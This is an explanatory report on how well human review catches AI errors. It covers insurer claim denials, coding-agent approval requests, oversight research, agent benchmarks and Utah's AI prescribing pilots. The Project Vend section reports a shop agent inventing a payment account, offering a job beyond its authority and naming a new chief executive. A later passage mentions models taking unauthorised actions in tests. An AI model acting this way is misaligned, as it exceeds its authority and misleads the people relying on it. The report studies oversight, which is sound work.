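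Nick van Terheyden, a physician, did appeal when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings. In a release that July, Cigna (2023) said the process covers a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. It also pointed out that the review happens after treatment, so a refusal can leave a patient with a bill but can't stop her care.

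Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no figure of its own. It says its medical directors look at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic claim information before they approve a refusal. It also says directors can apply the policies quickly because the policies already reflect the medical literature.

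Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed in March 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), Cigna had argued that its doctors' use of the algorithm met its health plans' requirement for a decision by a medical director. Drozd held that the plans' plain language didn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He decided only whether the patients' claims were plausible, not whether they were true, and he dismissed their claim for the benefits themselves.

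In October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). Under the schedule proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides would exchange arguments on that request until March 2027.

The published evidence doesn't establish how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. ProPublica cites a congressional committee's figures for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, a separate part of its business, where patients appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorization and won about 80% of those appeals. Patients are more likely to appeal a refusal that looks wrong, so the error rate among all refusals is probably much lower than 80%.

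If the former employees are right, the medical directors didn't have the patient's file, so even an attentive one couldn't have found out that there was a good reason for a test with a mismatched code. Several of the state laws on AI refusals require a clinician's independent judgement, which would be hard to exercise under those conditions.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Anthropic has the largest body of data on approval requests, which comes from its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's undated post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

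Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work. They may read a plan more closely than a command because it is one large decision instead of one of many small ones. They may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

To measure how often human reviewers catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier judges the agent's actions,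 blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and some may have guessed that nothing bad could happen. A programmer protecting her own company's database would probably read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers were professionals who knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but notes that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

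Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing.

Oversight changes as users gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

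That is a reasonable interpretation, but a count of interruptions doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. In the sample, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and sometimes because the agent was slow. Watching also suits programming better than most work, because a programmer can usually restore yesterday's version of a file. A nurse who interrupts an agent after it has sent a patient the wrong dose is too late. All these figures come from Anthropic, and its data on user behaviour concern a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software.

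### Undue trust and approval fatigue

Reviewers can miss errors through automation bias or approval fatigue. Automation bias is undue trust in the system, and it can affect a rested reviewer on the first case of the day. For example, a doctor might read a fluent reply about a stomach virus, find it plausible and stop looking for another explanation. Approval fatigue builds up as requests accumulate, and it can affect even a reviewer who distrusts the system.

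In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists followed many of the wrong suggestions.

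Anthropic's experiment helps to separate fatigue from undue trust. Fatigue during a session could explain why the catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, but not why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. Undue trust may explain much of that, though some testers may not have understood the commands or may not have cared. A company that only cut the number of requests would therefore bring the catch rate back to 17% at best.

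Reviewers also tend to trust a system more as it improves. Biro and colleagues, quoted in Medical Economics, suggest that their physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Improving an agent can therefore help less than its owner expects. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, but its reviewer now trusts it more, so the share of errors she catches falls from 60% to 20%. In 1,000 actions, she missed four of ten errors before the improvement and misses four of five after it.

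### Whether adding a person improves the result

Reviewers can catch an AI's errors, but they also overrule correct outputs. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. The second difference was small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

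Adding AI tended to improve results when people outperformed it, probably because they could tell when to ignore it. Adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI was better. Combining people and AI led to losses on tasks that involved a decision, but showed more promise on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

This finding seriously challenges the assumption that a human check can only help, but it doesn't settle whether dangerous actions should require human approval. Most of the experiments averaged performance over all cases, so a needless correction counted as much as a missed disaster. A reviewer who delays ten correct payments and stops one fraudulent transfer of $40,000 may lower average accuracy and still be worth paying. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's agents, and many used short laboratory tasks with participants who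 had no special expertise.

There is also field evidence that people can catch a machine's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff, who decided whether each report needed an investigation, were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

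The hotline staff hadn't known about the fault, but they had spoken to callers and could look up a family's history, so they could judge a case independently of the score. Cigna's medical directors had no comparable information, according to the former employees. This difference in information probably matters more to how many errors reviewers catch than whether an organisation's rules require a human signature.

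### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the software, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all of them rely on oversight that the evidence suggests people can't provide reliably.

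His second point is that such rules can legitimise flawed systems. Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy software that wrongly flags one honest claimant in ten as a fraud. An oversight rule lets the agency promise that an official will review every flag, instead of having to defend that error rate, and public debate shifts from the software to the official. If she catches a third of the mistakes, the agency still accuses one honest claimant in 15, and it can blame her for the mistakes she missed.

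Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead.

A defender of human review might answer that agencies under pressure to save money will automate anyway, and that a weak reviewer is better than none. The reviewer in the welfare example spares a third of the wrongly flagged claimants. Green's argument is strongest when an agency would adopt the system only with a reviewer, because the alternative is then not buying the software. It is weaker when the system is already running, because removing the reviewer would let more of its errors through. His demand for evidence applies in both cases, since even a useful reviewer shouldn't reassure anyone until somebody has measured what she catches.

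### Remedies that researchers have tested

Sending reviewers fewer requests has measurable benefits, at least for drug alerts. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One sorted its alerts by severity and stopped interrupting doctors for the mildest, while the other presented all alerts alike. Doctors at the first hospital still overrode most of the moderately severe alerts, but they heeded 29% of them, compared with 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%, but this comparison is less fair because the first hospital's software didn't let doctors override those alerts.

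Making a warning harder to dismiss can lead more people to heed it, but it can also delay necessary action. Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of an alert that nearly blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in Pablo Garcia's overdose. Doctors who saw the alert dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

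Showing reviewers the reasons for a proposal has had mixed results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced undue reliance when they made the answer much easier to check. Reviewers need to see the evidence to give genuine approval, but a persuasive paragraph from the agent may only make them more trusting. A clinic, for example, would do better to show the proposed dose beside the latest test result and highlight any conflict.

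Reviewers can also make their own decision before they see the agent's proposal. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Those who had to decide first or wait for the AI's suggestion followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who only received an explanation, but they liked the system less. Deciding first addresses automation bias, but it takes up much of the time that the agent would save, so it makes most sense for a small number of dangerous actions.

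Planted errors can keep reviewers used to finding errors even when real ones are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search for tools in images resembling baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In the group's later experiments (2007), short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback improved people's performance when targets became rare again. Airports similarly insert false images of weapons into screeners' displays.

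An office could mix known errors into an approval queue in the same way, as long as software kept them from taking effect. It could also use them to estimate each reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who caught 33 of 100 planted errors would probably have a true catch rate between 24% and 42% for errors of that kind, though her rate for real errors might be lower. There seems to be no published trial of whether planted errors raise the catch rate for an agent's orders, messages or refusals.

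There is less evidence for limiting reviewers' workload. Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) asked five radiologists to read some scans at their normal speed and others about twice as fast. The radiologists missed major findings in 10% of the scans they read at normal speed and about 27% of those they read faster. This is the expected direction, but five people are too few to base a limit on. American federal rules already limit laboratory staff who examine cervical smears by eye to 100 slides in 24 hours. A clinic that wanted a similar limit for approvals would have to find its own number, for instance by planting errors early and late in the day and setting the limit where the catch rate begins to fall.

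## Whether AI agents recognise when to stop and ask

Reviewers would have less to read, and might review it better, if an agent sent them only the cases it was likely to get wrong. Picking out those cases takes a different ability from completing tasks. The agent has to stop before acting when it lacks the information it needs, such as a recent test result before setting a dose, or the authority, such as permission to cancel a stranger's booking.

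Most tests measure competence, and an agent can score high on them without knowing when to ask. For example, two agents that each place 95 of 100 orders correctly would both score 95%, even if the first asked the purchasing manager about the remaining five and the second ordered the wrong parts.

Scoring can even discourage questions. If a test gives one point for a correct action and none for either a wrong action or a question, an agent with a 10% chance of being right still does better on average by acting. If a wrong action instead cost *w* points, acting would pay only when the chance *p* of being right satisfied

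*p* − (1 − *p*) × *w* > 0, which simplifies to *p* > *w* ÷ (1 + *w*).

If a correct action earns one point, asking earns none and a wrong action loses nine, the agent should ask unless it is more than 90% likely to be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about factual questions, and partly blames confident guessing on tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

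### Tests in simulated medical records

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 300 tasks written by two physicians. Half the tasks only required looking up information in a simulated record, and the other half required changing the record, for instance by ordering a drug. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed about 70% of the tasks overall, including 85% of the lookups and 54% of the changes. Those models are long out of date, but the test's design is still instructive.

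One kind of task required the agent to check a patient's potassium and, if it was low, to order 10 units of replacement for every 0.1 below the threshold. With a threshold of 3.5 and a result of 3.2, the correct order is 30 units. If the record also showed that the patient's kidneys had failed, which can make extra potassium fatal, a nurse would phone the doctor. The agent couldn't ask anyone because it had only three valid moves: read from the record, write to it, or finish. Any other reply counted as a failure, so a sensible question would have scored the same as a wrong dose.

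According to *Medmarks* (2026), version 2 of the test revised the instructions, added tools for arithmetic and formatting, and gave the agent a memory that stores a new instruction after each failure. These changes help an agent complete tasks, but it can still only read, write or end the conversation.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 harder tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Each took 27 tool calls on average. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks in a single attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32%. Newer models may well do better. The graders checked whether the right orders had reached the record and looked for unsafe recommendations in the agent's notes. An agent could refer a patient to a specialist, and some tasks called for it. But the 670 checkpoints cover finding data, reasoning,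 carrying out actions and writing them up, with no separate category for stopping to ask.

### The MIRA study

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested MIRA, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a simulated emergency department. They used 574 real cases from a Boston hospital, covering eight diseases. A second model played the patient and used the case notes to answer questions. MIRA could order tests, prescribe drugs, schedule operations and admit patients.

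Two groups of physicians worked through 311 of the cases in the same simulated record. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a group of four residents and two board-certified physicians. A physician also checked 468 of MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients. The numeric dose was right in 97.6% of them. The most common mistake, found in 15 prescriptions, was in how the drug should be given, such as by mouth or into a vein. The comparison with physicians may overstate MIRA's advantage, since they had to type questions to a simulated patient in unfamiliar software. Ferber and colleagues also acknowledge that the cases may have been in the model's training data.

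The study did penalise unnecessary orders. If *a* is the number of tests that both the agent and the hospital ordered, *b* the number that only the agent ordered, and *c* the number that only the hospital ordered, the score was

distance = 1 − *a* ÷ (*a* + 2*b* + *c*),

where 0 is a perfect match. Suppose the hospital ran ten blood tests and the agent ordered eight of them plus four others. The distance is 1 − 8 ÷ (8 + 8 + 2), or about 0.56. Without the four extra tests it would be 0.20. On blood tests MIRA scored 0.607 and the board-certified physicians 0.784, so MIRA came closer to what the hospital had done.

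MIRA couldn't gain anything by handing over a case. None of its 11 tools let it call a colleague, and the software made it conclude after 20 turns. In a separate experiment, the agent could also send patients home. It admitted all 38 patients who needed a bed and nine of the 42 who didn't. Those nine admissions were cautious errors, but they don't show that the agent could tell which cases were beyond its ability.

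Newer models have changed the results considerably. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) reports on a later version, MIRA-v2, running on three models. Its scores for supportive care in pancreatitis ranged from 51.5% with GLM-5 to 98.5% with Claude Sonnet 5. The higher score shows greater competence, but not whether the better model would also stop more often when it should.

### Customer service under a written policy

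Customer-service tests come closer to measuring this, because they include rules for when the agent must ask. The best known is τ-bench. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces part of τ-bench's airline policy. Before changing a booking, the agent must list the details and get an explicit "yes" from the customer. It must refuse requests that break the policy, and transfer the customer to a human agent only if it can't handle the request itself.

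Researchers in 2026 were mostly using a revised version, τ²-bench, which covers an airline, a shop and a telephone company. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some tasks require a refusal and the rest require a correct change, so an agent can't do well by always agreeing or always refusing. Software compares the final database with the correct one and checks a list of statements about the outcome. If the agent transfers a customer whose booking it should have changed, the database is wrong and the agent fails the task.

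So, unlike the medical tests, τ²-bench penalises both reckless actions and needless escalation. But it measures whether an agent follows a written rule about asking, and neither the gym nor Andrew Bird had written one for his agent. The scoring may also miss cases where an agent fails to ask. If the agent moves a customer to the right flight without waiting for her "yes", the database ends up correct, and the agent passes unless another check covers the omission.

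A single success is also weak evidence, because a language model can respond differently to the same request on another day. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) therefore reports two figures for up to four attempts. Pass@*k* is the share of tasks that the agent completes at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^*k* is the share it completes every time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

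pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> and pass^*k* = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts (pass@4), but only a 41% chance of succeeding in all four (pass^4). Pass@4 suits a programmer who can try four versions and keep one that works. A shop needs pass^4, because a customer who gets the wrong refund isn't helped when the agent handles the same request correctly for someone else.

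Repeated trials also show whether an agent's failures are predictable. On PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 completed 46% of tasks in one attempt and 28% in all three. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 10% (0.46 cubed), so it does some tasks dependably. A hospital could let the agent handle those and keep the others for staff, but it couldn't identify them from one trial, because of the 46 tasks the agent completes in a typical run, it fails about 18 in at least one of the other two runs.

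High scores on τ²-bench also call for caution. *PolicyBank* (2026) reports leading scores of about 98% on the telephone tasks and considers those tasks too easy to be useful, but adds that they depend much less on policy than the airline and shop tasks do. Even a 98% success rate means 200 failures in 10,000 requests. *PolicyBank* also notes that some answer keys contradict the written policy. *J-tau* (2026) reports that some tasks have no solution or no single right answer, and that the scoring method overstates some models' performance.

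Small ambiguities in a policy can change whether an agent passes a test, according to *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026). An agent that knows when to ask has good reason to consult a supervisor about an ambiguous policy, but it fails for doing so if the answer key accepts only one other action.

### How often agents ask

OpenAI tested how often Operator, a web-browsing agent it released in January 2025, asked for confirmation when it should have. Across 607 tasks in 20 risky categories, including purchases, the agent did so 92% of the time on average, according to its system card, or safety report. OpenAI has since replaced Operator, so the figure may not hold for current agents.

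If an agent fails to ask for approval one time in ten when it should, it takes 1,000 of 10,000 consequential actions without approval. At Operator's rate, it would take 800. Most of those actions would be correct, so the harm depends on how many of the errors are among them. The table assumes that 100 of the 10,000 actions are wrong. It compares reviewers who catch a third of the errors they see, like the physicians who checked drafted messages, with reviewers who catch 90%.

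| Who decides what a person sees | Wrong actions that nobody reviews | Wrong actions that take effect, weak reviewers | Wrong actions that take effect, good reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness holds every action | 0 | 67 | 10 |
| The agent misses one request in ten, and errors are spread evenly | 10 | 70 | 19 |
| The agent misses one request in ten, and half the errors are among those | 50 | 83 | 55 |

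The last row is probably more realistic than the second, because an agent doesn't ask about a dangerous request that it mistakes for a routine one. The agent's failure to ask matters most when the reviewers are good. With weak reviewers, it adds between 3 and 16 wrong actions to the 67 that would have happened anyway, while with good reviewers it nearly doubles the total or multiplies it by more than five.

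A confirmation rate means little without the rate of needless questions, because an agent that asked about everything would score 100%. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it has some ability to recognise difficulty. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting, and the most common reason was to offer the user a choice of approaches. A count of stops also leaves out the times when the agent should have stopped but didn't, and Doctronic's escalation rate has the same limitation. Official tests in 2026 recorded leading models taking unauthorised actions.

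### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows what can happen when an agent running a real business has to notice its own limits. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and messaged the customers, who were Anthropic employees.

The first phase, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also gave discounts to employees who pressed for them, announced that it would stop, and resumed them within days.

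In the second phase, newer models ran the shop, with better tools and instructions to check costs and delivery times before quoting. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but Claudius still didn't stop when it should have. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, were ready to go ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

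Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, but when someone reported shoplifting, it offered him a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also believed an employee's unsupported claim about a vote to name the AI manager and announced that another employee was now the actual chief executive.

| What Claudius did | Would a person's approval have stopped it? |
|---|---|
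| Sold metal cubes below cost | Probably, if the reviewer saw the cost beside the price. A fixed rule would be cheaper. |
| Gave an invented payment account | Only if the reviewer compared it with the real one |
| Was ready to agree to the onion contract | Only if the reviewer knew the law or consulted a lawyer |
| Offered someone a job | Yes, since anyone can see that a shop assistant may not hire staff |
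| Announced a new chief executive | Yes, if the people already in charge had to approve it |
| Ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 | No, because there was no action to hold |

Anthropic gave Claudius no means of paying, so a person had to check each purchase. Claudius had to ask another agent, Seymour Cash, to approve discounts and other lenient treatment. Seymour Cash refused over a hundred of these requests but granted about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled. Anthropic notes that both agents used the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots, so Seymour Cash was a poor check on Claudius.

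Many employees were deliberately trying to trick Claudius, so an ordinary shop would probably see fewer such failures. Anthropic suspects that many of the failures happened because the models were trained to be helpful, which made Claudius act like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, an agent may be least likely to stop and ask when a customer asks for something, which is when a shop most needs it to do so.

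### Whether the agent's own judgement can be the gate

Software can look for signs that an agent is unsure instead of waiting for the agent to ask. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) ran an agent five times on each of 551 emergency cases and measured how closely the five diagnoses agreed in meaning. Cases that scored at least 0.90 out of 1 stayed with the agent, and the rest went to a clinician.

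| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps the case | 269 | 3 |
| Clinician reviews the case | 230 | 49 |

The clinician's workload fell by half, but she still saw 49 of the 52 errors. About one in six of the cases she saw were errors, up from one in eleven, which should make them easier to catch.

Agreement between runs was a better guide to whether a diagnosis was correct than the model's apparent confidence. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the patient's history, so that the simulated patient could give unreliable answers, the agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%, and agreement also fell sharply. The probability that the model assigned to its diagnosis and the certainty of its wording changed much less, and in pneumonia cases both rose while accuracy fell. A system that asked for human approval only when the agent sounded unsure would have missed many of those errors.

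Even this method has limits as a gate. Three errors in 272 cases is about 1%, but with so few errors the true rate could easily be 3%. On a harder set of published cases, the best setting left only 32% to the agent, which got about one in ten of those wrong. The right threshold also changes with the model and the software, so each hospital would have to find its own. Five runs use about five times the computing of one. Repeating runs also can't expose a mistake the model makes every time, as when every run settled on a familiar bone marrow cancer in a patient who had an overactive gland.

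Agreement between runs also measures only doubt about the facts, not whether the agent has the authority to act. The clinic's scheduling agent might have renewed the patient's tablets in all five runs, so the clinic would still need a hard limit on prescribing.

The agent's judgement is therefore a useful added signal, but it shouldn't be the only check on a dangerous action. A clinic could hold every blood thinner renewal for a doctor to review, however sure the agent seems, and do the same for any other renewal that the agent flags or on which its runs disagree. For low-risk actions, where the clinic can tolerate an occasional mistake, it could reasonably use the same signal to decide which ones need no review.

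## What evidence justifies reducing human review

Utah has tried to specify in advance how much evidence a company needs before people can stop approving its agent's actions. In the state's prescription pilots, physicians approve every prescription at first, then move in stages to checking only a sample if the results are good. Utah has set aside its own rules on who may prescribe. The Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's staged review is therefore the main test these systems face before they act alone.

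### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The rules for Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient creates an account and proves her identity through an outside verification company.
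2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers.
3. The system looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a physician.
4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any tests that are due.
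5. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. If not, it escalates the case.

The AI must escalate complex or conflicting cases and any case in which the medicine may be causing a complication. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that an AI produced the renewal.

Doctronic may renew 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The list leaves out controlled substances and injections. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that it excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the memo's proposal of blood tests for patients on the blood thinner apixaban or the diuretic chlorthalidone, both of which are on the list. The memo also proposes that the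 AI ask about bleeding before every renewal of a blood thinner and never renew short courses of steroids such as prednisone on its own.

The state has since removed the heart rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### What the three phases require

News reports disagree about Doctronic's phases. Part 3C of the agreement sets them out.

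| Phase | Cases covered | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In January, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The signed agreement instead sets the number at 250 patients in total, across all medications. The state later changed the rule to one close to Becker's description. According to the state's FAQ, each medication group now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group.

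The change makes phase one much longer. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. If the state uses those classes as its groups, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group can advance.

The other disagreement is about phase two. Under part 3C, physicians review every case in phase two, and the 5–10% sample begins only in phase three. The Utah Department of Commerce described the phases the same way in its April reply to the Medical Board. Fierce Healthcare, however, says the company will check 10% of cases in phase two.

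Part 3C lists several performance measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold that Doctronic must meet. The state must approve each move to a new phase, so officials judge whether the results are good enough.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from Doctronic's first five months, when physicians were still approving every renewal. Applied to 1,000 requests, the published percentages give these numbers:

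| AI's decision | Physicians' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72%) | First physician agreed | 655 |
| | First physician wanted more information, but a second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate (28%) | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one physician agreed with 97%. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, so readers cannot calculate how much chance might have affected the percentages.

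Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. Utah has commissioned an independent evaluation, but the state's *Healthcare AI* slides for the Medical Board list it only as "initiated" and give no findings.

The 97% figure is biased upward because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had wanted more information, which could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 cases where the first agreed, and had objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have accepted only about 86% of the renewals.

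The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a stomach ulcer, the physician might not have known about it either. A reviewer with the patient's full medical record might have agreed less often.

The escalations are more reassuring, since they suggest that the AI errs on the side of caution. But Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. A retuned system would approve some cases that it used to escalate, and the physicians' agreement with its earlier approvals wouldn't show how well it handles those cases. The state's AI office said it wasn't rushing to make the system less cautious.

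The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, states that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents about three months after launch. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Physicians had approved every renewal issued by then, so this record covers the AI and a physician working together.

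### The other prescribing pilots

Utah has approved three more companies to prescribe with AI. Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion must escalate any patient who is pregnant or shows signs of suicidality, mania or severe side effects. August AI renews long-term medicines for stable adults.

Nolla Health's app goes further because it can start a treatment. It scores a patient's acne from photographs and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that the risk is low because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

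Nolla's conditions are stricter than Doctronic's. Nolla can advance only if its prescriptions match the reviewing physician's decision at least 95% of the time, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The app must also catch every "hard stop", a case in which a patient doesn't qualify for the drug and must go to a physician at once. Two physicians review each prescription in the first phase. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the Medical Board will oversee the reviews, which makes them more independent than Doctronic's.

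| Company | Approval before sending | Review of every case afterwards | Later sample | Condition for advancing | Latest reported status, to early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per medication group | 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | State approval, with no set agreement rate | Last reported in phase one; first term ended in October |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% | Approved; current phase not reported |
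| August AI | All cases at first | In later phases | Not reported | Written state approval | Announced on 5 October |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | 400 patients, reviewed weekly | At least 10% a month | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Available to patients since 5 October |

Doctronic's permission from the state ended in late October 2026 unless the state extended its 12-month agreement. According to the FAQ, an extension isn't automatic, and neither Holland & Knight nor HealthDay reported one in early November. Neither source reported that any of the four companies had moved beyond approval in advance.

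The first physicians' 91% agreement with Doctronic's AI falls short of the 95% required of Nolla. The more generous figure of 97% would satisfy Nolla's condition but not Legion's. If escalations count too, the first physicians agreed with the AI in about 85% of all requests (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69). An agreement rate therefore means little until the state specifies which decisions count and who settles disagreements.

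### What a clean record proves

Suppose physicians find no serious error in the first *n* cases. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate |
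|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

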